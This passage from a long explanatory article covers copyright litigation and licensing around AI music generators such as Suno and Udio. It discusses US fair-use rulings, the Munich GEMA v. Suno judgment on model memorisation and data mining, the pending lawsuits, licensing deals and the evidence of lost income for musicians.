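If generated tracks increased total plays by 5 per cent and the royalty pool stayed the same size, payments to everyone else would fall by about 4.8 per cent (1 − 1/1.05). An artist whose songs no company had copied would lose the same percentage as one whose entire catalogue was used for training. A generator trained only on licensed music could cause the same loss. The harm is therefore hard to trace to the copying of any one song, even though it is easy to see for musicians as a group.

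### What the first American rulings decided

According to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Saylor grants extension in UMG v. Suno* (2025), three American judges had ruled on fair use in AI training by October 2025, though none of the cases was about music.

In February 2025, Judge Stephanos Bibas became the first judge to rule on whether AI training is fair use, as Jenner & Block's *Use of Copyrighted Works in AI Training Is Not Fair Use* explains. Ross Intelligence had trained a search tool on material from Thomson Reuters, which owned a competing legal research service, and Bibas ruled that this wasn't fair use. Ross's tool didn't generate new text, so Suno could leave the case out when it told the Munich court that there were only two American rulings on generative models.

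In June 2025, Judge William Alsup held in *Bartz v. Anthropic* that training a language model on books was highly transformative and fair use. He ruled separately on how Anthropic had obtained the books, finding that buying and scanning them was fair use but downloading pirated copies for a permanent library was not. Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the case.

The labels can use that distinction against Suno by comparing stream ripping to piracy. The comparison isn't exact, because a pirate library has no right to offer its books, while owners themselves put many of the recordings on YouTube for people to hear. But owners who allow streaming haven't necessarily agreed to downloads, so a judge could accept or reject the comparison.

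Judge Vince Chhabria ruled in *Kadrey v. Meta* two days after Alsup's ruling. Meta won, mainly because the authors had offered too little evidence of harm to their market. Chhabria wrote that training on protected works without permission would be illegal in many circumstances, and that a flood of competing machine-made works could count as harm. Alsup had rejected that view of harm, comparing it to complaining that schoolchildren who learn to write will produce competing works. Both judges took the same position as Suno on lost training fees.

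The labels may have better evidence of competition than the authors did, because Suno's product is songs, while a chatbot has many uses besides writing novels. According to Music Business Worldwide's *Why a fight over 61,000 recordings could shape the future*, the labels argue that generated tracks compete with the recordings that Suno and Udio used for training.

The judges in *Bartz* and *Kadrey* both found training highly transformative, as Suno told the Munich court, but neither had evidence that the model gave users substantial copies of the plaintiffs' books. GEMA and the labels say they have such evidence for songs. The rulings also don't bind the judges in the music cases, who may find one more persuasive than the other.

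The case closest to music is *Concord v. Anthropic*, in which music publishers sued over song lyrics. The publishers asked Judge Eumi Lee in March 2026 to find that Anthropic had infringed their rights, and Anthropic asked her to rule that its use was fair. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Concord Music Group v. Anthropic I* lists a hearing on 21 October 2026 and a request by several music organisations, including the record labels' trade association, to file a brief supporting the publishers. The case concerns only words, so it can't settle how fair use applies to a melody or a recording. But lyrics already have a licensing market, so the case's market questions are more relevant to songwriters than those in cases about novels.

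### Why a German court could judge American training

Suno objected that its training had taken place entirely in the United States and was outside a German court's jurisdiction. LG München I relied on a special German rule for collecting societies, the organisations that manage rights for many owners. If someone has infringed rights in several places, the rule lets a society bring all its claims before one of the courts with jurisdiction.

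German lawmakers designed the rule in the 1960s and gave the example of a promoter who puts on unlicensed events in different towns. The court found nothing in the wording that limits the rule to infringements in Germany, as long as at least one took place there. Because GEMA could sue in Munich over Suno's German service, it could add a claim about the training in the United States.

Suno said that this reading violated international law. The court replied that international law strictly limits where a state may enforce a judgment but gives it more freedom to decide which disputes its courts may hear. The court added that the case had enough connection to Germany in any event, because GEMA is based there, most of the songwriters are German, and the training made the German service possible.

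The court's reading is bold, because lawmakers who were thinking of travelling promoters probably didn't expect the rule to reach a company on another continent. GEMA's win is also limited. The court can hear the case, but GEMA can't enforce a judgment against Suno's training in the United States without help from American authorities. As Reed Smith points out, only collecting societies can use the rule, so it wouldn't help a songwriter who sued Suno alone.

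The court then applied American law to the training and ruled for GEMA. It ordered Suno to stop copying the songs in the United States to train a music model without GEMA's consent. GEMA says in *Court rules in favour of music creators* that Suno has breached both American and German copyright law.

Suno had also argued that an American judge would grant a permanent ban only after considering whether money could repair the harm, and what fairness and the public interest required. It said GEMA hadn't met those conditions and the Munich judges lacked the facts to apply them. The judges imposed the ban anyway. An American judge may find the ruling interesting, but doesn't have to follow a German trial court's view of American law.

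### Holding a song in the model

In German law, a copy is any physical fixation of a work that lets people perceive it, directly or with a device. LG München I found that Suno's model, which was on servers in Germany, had memorised the six songs, and concluded that the servers held copies of them.

Suno replied that nobody can read a song out of a list of parameters, and that no "parameter player" exists. The court said that the generator acts as the player, like the device needed to play an MP3 file, and that a user needs only a screen and a simple request to hear the music. The court also compared the model to a type of image file that scatters the information about a picture throughout the file.

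Suno then relied on an EU ruling that denied copyright to the taste of a cheese because nobody could identify the taste precisely and objectively. The court said that its own case was about music, not taste, and that the EU test decides what counts as a work, not what counts as a copy.

The court held that variation in a generator's output doesn't change what the model contains. That variation does weaken the comparison with an MP3, which plays the same song every time.

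The English High Court reached a different result for an image generator in November 2025. In *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, it held that a model that doesn't store or reproduce any works isn't an infringing copy. This ruling is easier to reconcile with the Munich decision than it looks, because the Munich judges recognised the songs in tracks before them.

This part of the Munich judgment protects only songs that a model has memorised. Morrison Foerster's *Munich Regional Court Finds Unlicensed AI Music Training Infringing* similarly describes the infringement as depending on whether the model reproduces the works in response to fairly simple requests. A songwriter who can prove that Suno trained on a song but can't get the model to reproduce any of it would need other evidence that the model memorised the song.

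The outcome also depends on where the model is kept. After the hearing, Suno told the court it no longer kept any model on German servers. The judges disregarded this because it came too late, and said it wouldn't have been enough without a binding promise backed by a penalty. In a future case, a company could try to avoid this claim by keeping its model out of Germany, but it would still have to answer for the music it delivers to German users.

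### Why the text and data mining exception failed

EU law lets people copy works they can lawfully access for text and data mining, which means analysing them automatically to find patterns, trends and correlations. Owners can opt out by reserving their rights. Suno argued that this exception covered any copy in its model.

LG München I agreed that the exception applies to AI training in principle, citing a December 2025 decision by a higher court in Hamburg in a case about LAION, the organisation behind LAION-DISCO-12M. But it divided building and using a generator into three phases: preparing the training data, training the model, and answering users' requests. The exception covers copies that a developer needs to prepare the data for analysis. It doesn't cover a song that ends up in the trained model, because that copy isn't there to help with further analysis.

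The court supported this by explaining that the exception for text and data mining gives owners no payment because extracting mere information from a song doesn't compete with the song. That reasoning no longer holds when the model can reproduce the song. Suno replied that the exception should cover every copy that results from the analysis, at whatever stage, but the wording supports the court's reading because it permits only copies made for mining.

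The court also said that the exception doesn't cover training on protected works at all if developers have no technical means of preventing memorisation. This could affect far more than the six songs, because no developer can promise that a large model has memorised nothing. Suno objected that this reading would restrict a lawful business. The court replied that Suno could buy a licence, and that neither German nor EU law recognises a business model that lets a company profit from other people's property for free.

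The court also refused the exception because Suno had got around the rolling cipher and so lost the lawful access that the exception requires. A company that had obtained the same recordings lawfully would avoid this objection, but not the one about memorisation.

Suno also argued that, under the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, a company that publishes a summary of its training data has done all that copyright law requires. The court rejected this argument because lawmakers introduced the summary to help copyright owners enforce their rights.

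Because of these findings, the court didn't need to decide whether GEMA or YouTube had validly reserved the rights in the songs. It also didn't decide whether the exception would have covered Suno's preparation of the training data, because Suno had done that work in the United States. The exception may still allow a company to prepare training data in Germany if its sources are lawful and no one has reserved the rights.

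### Delivering a similar track

GEMA also had to show that the generated tracks contained something its songwriters owned. Suno argued that none of the six songs was original enough for copyright. LG München I disagreed, noting that Suno's own expert had found some originality in parts of several songs. The court then asked whether an ordinary listener would recognise at least one original element in the generated track. The judges considered themselves ordinary listeners and refused to appoint an expert.

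"Rasputin" shows how this differs from counting matching notes. Part of its verse closely resembles a Turkish folk song, so the court found the originality in how the songwriters had joined the verse to a new chorus. In Suno's version, the chorus moves to a different key from the original's, and its tune would work as a lower harmony to the original. The court still found the song recognisable because the rhythm was identical and the track kept the contrast between a folk-like verse and a bluesy chorus. A tester who compared only the pitches might call the chorus a weak match.

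Suno said that GEMA's staff had made the tracks by typing in the lyrics, and that Suno had only provided the software. The court looked at who had controlled the content. Suno had chosen the training data and designed and trained the model, while GEMA's requests hadn't specified the music. Repeating a request didn't steer the result either, because neither the request nor the model had changed.

The court suggested that a user who deliberately provokes a copy could take over responsibility for the result. Someone who uploads a famous recording and asks for a close imitation would be a likely example, though the judges didn't discuss that case.

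Suno also claimed the protection that EU law gives to services that only store what their users post. The court disagreed, holding that the tracks were Suno's own content because its model had produced them. It also held that Suno had been at least negligent, because researchers had known since 2021 that a model can store training data and reproduce it.

The court rejected one of GEMA's claims, that Suno was "making the songs available to the public", which in German law means that people can reach a work where and when they choose. The court said that a user who may need up to 176 attempts, as many as GEMA's staff made for one song, can't do that. GEMA also hadn't submitted its other tracks as evidence of more frequent copying. The court relied instead on a broader right to communicate a work to the public, which doesn't require such reliable access. The law firm CMS's summary wrongly says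 that the court found a breach of the making-available right.

American law would treat the same tracks differently depending on whether the owner of a recording or the owner of a composition sued. The copyright statute lets anyone make a new recording that imitates the sounds of an existing one, however closely, which helps explain why the labels have focused on the training. But using a new singer and new instruments is no defence to copying a composition.

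### How far the Munich judgment reaches

The judgment wasn't final when CMS described it. According to Simmons & Simmons' *GEMA v Suno AI* (2026), an appeal would go to a higher court in Munich, and GEMA's earlier win against OpenAI in November 2025 is already under appeal.

GEMA can enforce the four bans before an appeal ends if it puts up €150,000 as security for each, to cover Suno's losses in case a higher court reverses the decision. If Suno breaks a ban, the court can fine it up to €250,000 for each violation.

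For four of the six songs, Suno must also tell GEMA how much it used them and what it earned from them, and pay damages. This doesn't apply to "Forever Young" and "Big in Japan" because one of their three composers hadn't signed an agreement with GEMA. The other two composers could authorise GEMA to seek a ban, but couldn't grant it exclusive rights without him.

The EU Court of Justice has final authority to interpret the EU rules that the Munich judges applied. In *Like Company v. Google*, a Hungarian court asked it in 2025 whether training a chatbot involves copying, whether the text and data mining exception covers that copying, and whether the provider is responsible for what the chatbot produces. A German appeal court would have to follow the EU court's interpretation, even if that meant overturning parts of the Munich judgment. The case concerns a news publisher's text, but the exception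 is the same for music.

GEMA says the verdict has "global significance", as DW's *German court rules that AI music firm violated copyrights* (2026) reported. For now, it directly affects only six songs and two versions of Suno's model. Its reasoning could help other European collecting societies, including GEMA's Danish counterpart Koda, which sued Suno in Copenhagen in November 2025, if they can show that a model has memorised a song.

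### Where the lawsuits stood in December 2026

| Case | Court | Music at issue | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal and Sony v. Suno (2024) | Massachusetts | About 560 recordings | Motions on fair use due in 2027 |
| Universal and Sony v. Suno (2026) | Massachusetts | 60,202 recordings | Suno asked for a pause on 30 October |
| Sony v. Udio (2024) | New York | 333 works | Udio must hand over a sample of its logs by 18 December |
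| Sony v. Udio (2026) | New York | Thousands of recordings | Sony filed it in July |
| Justice v. Suno (2025) | Massachusetts | Independent artists' recordings | Proposed class action |
| GEMA v. Suno (2025) | Munich | Six compositions | GEMA largely won; not final |
| Koda v. Suno (2025) | Copenhagen | Works by Koda's members | Koda filed it in November 2025 |

In the labels' first case against Suno, the judge hasn't yet ruled on fair use. Both sides are expected to ask for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial on questions where the important facts aren't in dispute. In October 2025, the deadline for those requests was 6 June 2026. By December it was 14 August 2026, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Saylor grants amended scheduling order in Suno case* (2025), which also notes that Warner had settled, leaving Universal and Sony as the plaintiffs. In March 2026 the judge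 moved the deadline to 8 January 2027, according to the same site's *Summary judgment in UMG Recordings v. Suno pushed back* (2026).

Some press coverage missed this. On 9 June, Tech Times' *Musicians Sue Warner and Universal Over AI Settlement Money* (2026) still described the cases against Suno and Udio as heading for a "pivotal summer 2026 ruling". A fair use hearing was scheduled for 15 July, but it was in a different case, *Concord v. Anthropic*, and the court later moved it to October.

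By July, the deadline for filing requests in the Suno case had moved further back, to 9 April 2027. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *UMG Recordings v. Suno* reports that the two sides have since proposed 22 June 2027. In *Concord*, the October hearing date was almost seven months after the publishers' request. If Suno's case took as long, the hearing would be in January 2028.

The labels' second suit grew out of their attempt to add 61,026 recordings to the first. Judge Saylor thought the extra works belonged in a parallel case, according to PayAuthors' *Universal and Sony labels file a second suit against Suno* (2026), so the labels filed one on 18 September over 60,202 recordings. The number matters because American courts can award a fixed sum for each infringed work, from $750 up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. If the court counted every recording as a separate work, the total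 would range from

60,202 × $750 ≈ $45 million

to

60,202 × $150,000 ≈ $9 billion

while the maximum for the roughly 560 recordings in the first case is about $84 million.

PayAuthors' *Suno's answer to the labels' second suit* (2026) reports that Suno's defences in the second case include fair use and copyright misuse. Copyright misuse means that an owner has used a copyright to gain control over something the copyright doesn't cover, such as a competing product. PayAuthors' *Suno asks the court to pause the labels' second suit* (2026) reports that on 30 October Suno asked the judge to pause the second case until he rules on summary judgment in the first.

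A pause would save both sides from arguing the same point twice, but a ruling in the first case may not settle everything in the second. Campbell reports that the new suit also targets Suno's v6 models. A decision about recordings that Suno copied from YouTube for its early models wouldn't necessarily settle whether it may train a new model on the output of an old one.

Sony is the only major label still suing Udio, because Universal and Warner have settled. Sony's second New York suit covers thousands of recordings, according to Law360's *Sony Lobs Another Copyright Suit Against AI Music Generator*.

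Independent musicians mostly rely on class actions, in which a few people sue on behalf of many. The country musician Anthony Justice and his company 5th Wheel Records brought one against Suno in Massachusetts. According to the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the lawsuit focuses on independent artists, whom the major labels' case doesn't cover. A court has to approve the group before the outcome can apply to its other members.

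In the autumn of 2026, ChatGPT Is Eating the World counted nine music cases against Suno in American courts: five before one judge in northern California, three before Judge Saylor and one in Illinois. Jason Isbell's case, covered in Law360's *Jason Isbell Says Suno Exploits Identities Like 'The Borg'*, concerns musicians' identities rather than the copying of songs, so it could succeed even if the training is fair use.

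Anyone thinking of joining a US copyright case should check whether and when they registered the song with the US Copyright Office. An owner can usually claim the fixed sums only if they registered the work before the infringement began or within three months of publishing it. Without timely registration, a musician can claim only actual losses and the company's profits from the infringement, which are very hard to prove for one song among tens of millions.

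## How musicians can license or refuse training

Musicians who find one of their songs in a dataset should first check their old contracts, because the person who wrote or played a song often doesn't control whether an AI company may use it. A label usually controls the recording, and a publisher or collecting society usually controls the composition. Nialler9 recommends checking whether a contract allows the label or publisher to pursue AI claims on the musician's behalf, and warns that many older contracts are unclear about this.

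In many countries, collecting societies rather than publishers control the "mechanical rights" that cover copying a composition for training (Complete Music Update, *NMPA unveils AI licensing deals with Udio and Klay*, 2026). A songwriter there who asks only the publisher may get the wrong answer. Whoever holds the rights should be able to say whether they have licensed the song for training and how they will pass on the money.

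Musicians can also license a song by accident if they upload it to Suno. According to Music Business Worldwide, Suno's terms of service give it a "perpetual, irrevocable" licence to whatever users submit and let it train models on those submissions. Suno says it used people's preferences to build its newest models, not the audio they uploaded. The terms still allow training on uploads, though, and a songwriter can avoid granting this permission by not uploading demos.

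### Reserving rights

Under the EU's text and data mining exception, owners can opt out, and for music online they should do so in a form that software can read. One way is to put an instruction in a web page's code, as Universal Music Group (2026) did with the tag "noai" on the page announcing its licence with ElevenLabs. The tag is a request that a developer's software can ignore.

The tag also covers only the page it is on. Suno took songs from YouTube, where musicians don't control the code, so a tag on a band's own website wouldn't have stopped it. The main benefit is legal, because a dated reservation makes it harder for a company to argue, as Suno did in Munich, that nobody had objected to data mining. The reservation doesn't cover earlier copying, and American fair use has no equivalent opt-out.

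### Why removal from a list doesn't reach the model

An artist can ask a dataset's maintainer to delete an entry, but this won't change copies people have already downloaded. If the dataset lists YouTube links, taking the video off YouTube would break the link in every copy, but anyone who had already saved the audio would keep it.

An AI company can delete the audio from its training dataset, which keeps the song out of the next model but doesn't change the current one. At each step of training, the software updates the parameters θ roughly like this:

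θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η × g(θₜ)

Here g is the gradient for the current batch of songs and η sets the step size. Once a song has changed θ, the software calculates every later gradient from the changed parameters. The company can't simply subtract the song's contribution afterwards, because all the later steps would have been slightly different without it.

The surest remedy is to train a new model without the song, which is expensive. Unlearning, the technique Sony AI used to trace influence, is cheaper, but it may leave some of the song in the model even if the model gets worse at reproducing it. A company can also block outputs that match the song, which protects the musician from copies but leaves the model unchanged.

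### Joining a claim

A lawsuit can get a musician money and access to the company's files, which a removal request can't. A collecting society or publisher may already be suing on behalf of some songwriters. Music Business Worldwide reports that the Canadian collecting society SOCAN filed a claim against Suno on 2 September 2026, and that the publisher Round Hill Music sued Suno and the data-scraping firm Bright Data on 17 August. Round Hill says its damages could approach or exceed $1 billion. Members of a society that has sued can ask whether the claim includes their songs.

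Anyone in a class action should also check what rights they would give up in a settlement, which might pay for past copying in exchange for permission to keep using the music. Nialler9 similarly advises caution about "blanket" licences, in which a company pays a collective fee instead of asking each musician.

### Who has licensed what

Since October 2025, the largest rightsholders have been licensing music to the companies they once sued, or to their competitors.

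| Deal | Who chooses to take part | Music covered | Where the output may go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal and Udio, October 2025 | Artists can opt in or out of training | Recordings and compositions | Stays on Udio |
| Warner and Udio, November 2025 | Artists and songwriters opt in through Warner | Recordings and compositions | Stays on Udio |
| Warner and Suno, November 2025 | Warner picks the training music; artists opt in to the use of their voice and likeness | Music that Warner supplies | Paying users can download it, up to a monthly limit |
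| Merlin and Udio, January 2026 | Member labels and distributors | Recordings | Stays on Udio |
| Kobalt and Udio, April 2026 | Artists and songwriters opt in through Kobalt | Music from Kobalt's catalogue | Stays on Udio |
| NMPA and Udio, June 2026 | Independent American publishers | Compositions | Stays on Udio |
| Believe and Suno, September 2026 | Artists and labels | Music from participants | Users can release it through Believe and its service TuneCore |
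| Universal and ElevenLabs, September 2026 | Artists and songwriters | Music from participants | Platform still in development |

"Opt in" can mean allowing a company to train a model on a song, or allowing users to make new tracks with an artist's voice or composition. SiliconANGLE (2025) quotes the announcement of Warner's deal with Suno as promising an opt-in for the use of artists' names, likenesses, voices and compositions "in new AI songs". But Suno's chief product officer, Jack Brody, told Music Business Worldwide that Warner decided which music to hand over for training. So a Warner artist who never opted in could still have songs in Suno's training dataset.

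Universal seems to offer more choice, since Planet Money reports that its artists can opt in or out of training itself. Merlin (2026), which negotiates for independent labels and distributors, describes training on music from "participating Merlin members". Those members are companies, so artists may have to rely on their label or distributor to ask them first. When the companies announced the deal, Complete Music Update (2026) also questioned whether artists and session musicians would be asked.

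Music Business Worldwide's *After Universal, Warner, and Merlin deals, now Udio inks licensing agreement* (2026) mentions the opt-in for Kobalt songwriters when describing the covers, remixes and new songs that Udio's users will make, so it is unclear whether those songwriters can refuse training separately.

Universal has favoured a "walled garden", a platform that users can't export music from. Udio's version is an app called Starstruck, which it planned to launch in 2026. Cherie Hu, who runs the research newsletter Water & Music, saw a recording of a private demonstration. *A scoop on Udio's upcoming app, Starstruck* (Hu, 2026) describes four modes: covering a song in another artist's style, keeping the lyrics but rewriting the music, changing a recording's genre, and putting the user's own lyrics in an artist's voice. Users must always pick a specific artist and song. The artist's side,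 usually a label, owns the resulting recording.

Udio plans to encrypt its streams, add inaudible watermarks and supply fingerprints so that other services can block copies. The fingerprints work only if distributors and streaming services check for them. Udio has also lost listeners by closing its platform. Hu found that the top tracks on Udio's existing site got about 100 plays a month, compared with more than 200,000 for Suno's. Musicians may be safer on a closed platform, but they will earn little from it if few people use it.

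Suno still lets paying users download their tracks for use elsewhere. It announced monthly download limits as part of the Warner deal, but promised in *A new chapter in music creation* that Suno Studio, its professional tool, would keep unlimited downloads, so the limits may do little to restrain the heaviest users.

Other companies have taken licences too. Klay, an AI music company, signed licensing deals with all three major labels, including Sony, before launching. Spotify made a deal with Universal in May 2026 for a paid tool that lets fans make covers and remixes, and extended it through Merlin in August.

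### Whether Suno replaced its models

Suno had promised to launch licensed models in 2026 and withdraw the old ones. It launched its v6 models on 9 September and said it would retire the previous models the same day. The press reports date from the launch, so they don't confirm that Suno withdrew every old model. Retiring a model only ends users' access to it. Suno can keep the parameters, and may have to while the lawsuits continue.

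Brody says that Suno trained v6 "from scratch" on different data, with nothing from Universal or Sony. Axios' *Suno launches new AI music models with Warner, BMG* (2026) lists Suno's user data as well as licensed Warner music as the sources at launch, with music from BMG, Believe and TuneCore to follow.

"From scratch" normally means that the developer copied no parameters from an older model, but the new model can still learn from the older one's output. Suno says the user data consists of preferences: it generates two versions of each song and records signs of which one the user liked. A common way to learn from such choices is to give each track a score r, and adjust the scores until this formula fits what people chose:

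P(user prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r_B − r_A))

A single choice between two tracks carries very little information, so v6 is unlikely to have picked up the tune of "Forever Young" this way. But software has to process both tracks to learn what people liked about them, and Suno's older models made many of those tracks. Suno's Californian notice also suggests that v6 may have learned from the tracks themselves, which could pass on a memorised tune much more easily.

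Brody's assurance about Universal and Sony may not cover compositions either. A Warner recording can contain a song that another publisher owns, and Warner can't license the song without the publisher's permission. Unless Warner supplied only recordings of songs it could also clear, Suno may have trained v6 on compositions whose owners never agreed. The Next Web's *Suno launches AI music models trained on licensed Warner and BMG catalogue* criticizes Suno for not disclosing which catalogues it used or how much music they contained. A Warner artist can instead ask Warner, which knows what it supplied.

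### The musicians' union and its missing list

The companies haven't published the financial terms of the Suno and Udio settlements, and Suno has fought in court to keep Universal and Sony from seeing its Warner agreement. According to RouteNote, Udio had not shared the payment rates in its Merlin deal or said whether it would pay for music it had already used.

This secrecy is partly why the American Federation of Musicians, a union that represents tens of thousands of players, sued Universal and Warner in New York on 5 June 2026. In its *First Amended Complaint and Jury Trial Demand* (2026), the union alleges that the labels licensed thousands of its members' recordings to AI companies without paying or crediting the players. The union hasn't seen the licences, so it relies on press reports and the labels' announcements.

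The claim rests on a "new use" clause in the union's contract with the labels. If a label uses a recording for a purpose the contract doesn't cover, it must pay the players what they would have earned under the union agreement for that purpose. It must also tell the union which recordings are involved, who performed on them, what the new use is and who has licensed them.

Music Business Worldwide's *US musicians’ union files amended lawsuit against Universal and Warner* (2026) reports that Universal calls the clause "a rate-conversion provision, not an open-ended royalty provision". Universal argues that the clause applies only if another union agreement already sets a rate. Given the wording, this is a reasonable argument about money, because it's hard to work out what players would have earned under an agreement that doesn't exist. The argument seems weaker for the duty to identify the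 recordings, which doesn't need a rate. Warner accuses the union of using the lawsuit to gain an advantage in negotiations over the next contract, in which AI is a central issue. Both labels asked the court to dismiss the case, and the judge set a timetable for written arguments that ran until 11 September.

The list could matter more to an individual player than the payment, because a session guitarist could learn from it which of their recordings a label had licensed, and to which company. It would only show permission to train, so the guitarist would need other evidence that Suno or Udio had used the recording.

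The union's claim that Udio lets users put generated recordings on services such as Spotify is out of date, because Udio closed its platform as part of the Universal settlement. The claim was an allegation in the labels' lawsuit.

Musicians outside the big catalogues have fewer options. After the Universal settlement, the Artist Rights Alliance, a musician-led group, said that licensing must be open to all creators, "not just to major corporate copyright holders", in a story carried by LexisNexis (2025). The later deals partly meet this demand. An independent artist may be able to take part through a Merlin distributor or TuneCore, and a small publisher can sign the template agreement that the NMPA, the American music publishers' association, negotiated with Udio. Someone who only uploads songs to YouTube has no comparable representative, and none of these deals pays them if Suno trained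 its old models on their songs.

### Dividing the money

The simplest method is to pay by share of the catalogue:

payment = pool × owner's licensed songs / all licensed songs

Suno's subscriptions were bringing in more than $300 million a year by February 2026. If Suno shared a tenth of that equally among ten million songs (the share and the number of songs are both hypothetical), each song would earn $3 a year, split between the recording and the composition. Recordings earn more than three times as much as compositions on streaming services, and the same split here would leave the songwriter's side less than 75 cents. The NMPA's agreements with Udio and Klay divide the money equally, which would give the songwriter's side $1.50.

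Equal payments are easy to calculate, but they give a little-known song as much as a hit. A rightsholder could weight songs by popularity instead. Suno leaves the decision to its partners. Brody says rightsholders are responsible for distributing their share of the revenue. Two musicians whose songs Suno used in the same way could therefore earn different amounts if they have different labels.

Another method is to pay by estimated influence:

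payment for a song = money from a track × song's influence / total influence of all songs

The best attribution methods are still too unreliable to determine how much each musician is paid, though paying by influence sounds fairer. Some songs get negative scores because they make an output less likely, and somebody would have to decide how to handle those scores. Hits with many versions in the dataset could also earn almost nothing, because removing one version at a time underestimates their influence.

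Udio's chief executive, Andrew Sanchez, says in Music Business Worldwide's *Udio CEO Andrew Sanchez on ‘walled gardens’ in AI music* (2026) that it "just doesn't make sense" to assign percentages of an output to training songs. He compares a model to a person who makes up a melody and can't say which childhood song inspired it. The comparison is weak because a developer can retrain a model without a particular song, though at great cost, while nobody can raise a person again without one. Sanchez also has a commercial reason to prefer a simpler system.

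Starstruck avoids the problem by paying for the artist and song that a user selects, a choice that is easy to record and hard to dispute. It will pay each time someone creates a track, and Kobalt's chief digital officer says songwriters will earn significantly more than they do from streaming. But this method favours famous artists. Musicians whose music helped train the model earn no such royalty if nobody selects them, and would have to rely on whatever Udio pays for training.

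### Evidence of lost income

The most widely cited estimate of the harm to musicians is a forecast by the consultancy PMP Strategy, commissioned by CISAC, the international body for authors' collecting societies. PMP Strategy estimated that generative AI could reduce music creators' revenue by 24 per cent by 2028, or €4 billion a year, with a total loss of €10 billion from 2023 to 2028. The figures exclude record companies and publishers. They imply that creators would otherwise earn about €16.7 billion in 2028 (4 / 0.24).

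CISAC's members have an interest in a high estimate, though that doesn't make it wrong. A bigger limitation is that the estimate is a forecast, so it doesn't measure how much anyone has already lost. Some of the predicted loss could also come from licensed generators.

The American Dollar, an instrumental duo, allege in a lawsuit filed in May 2026 that Suno cut their licensing revenue by nearly 80 per cent, Music Business Worldwide reports. The claim is plausible, because someone who needs background music for a video may not care who made it. But it concerns only one act, whose revenue could have fallen after Suno's launch for other reasons, such as the loss of a large client. The duo would have a stronger case if they could name customers who had switched to Suno, or show that similar acts in markets less exposed to AI music had kept their income.

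Deezer's *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (2026) reports that the streaming service received nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day in October, up from 10,000 in January 2025. On peak days, these tracks made up more than half of all new music. But they accounted for only 1 to 3 per cent of listening, and Deezer found that up to 85 per cent of those plays in 2025 were faked to collect royalties.

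Deezer doesn't pay for plays it identifies as fraudulent. If the 85 per cent figure still holds, genuine plays of AI music make up between

1% × 0.15 = 0.15% and 3% × 0.15 = 0.45%

of the total. On Deezer, then, generated tracks probably take less than half a per cent of the royalties that would otherwise go to musicians. They may take more on other services, because Deezer keeps AI music out of its recommendations and other services may catch less of the fraud. Deezer also sells its detection software, so it benefits when the industry worries about AI music.

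In November, Deezer (2026) announced that 74 per cent of streaming users thought their playlists contained no fully AI-generated music, but that 57 per cent of people actually had some. The first figure comes from a survey in eight countries. The second comes from a different group, about 53,000 people who moved to Deezer from other services in October, and it includes anyone with at least one AI track, even in a library of thousands of songs. In the survey, 69 per cent of people said they thought fully AI-generated music threatens musicians' livelihoods.

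Streaming figures also exclude much of the work musicians may be losing. If a company generates music for an advertisement instead of licensing a track from The American Dollar, the duo loses a fee, but Deezer's data doesn't change.
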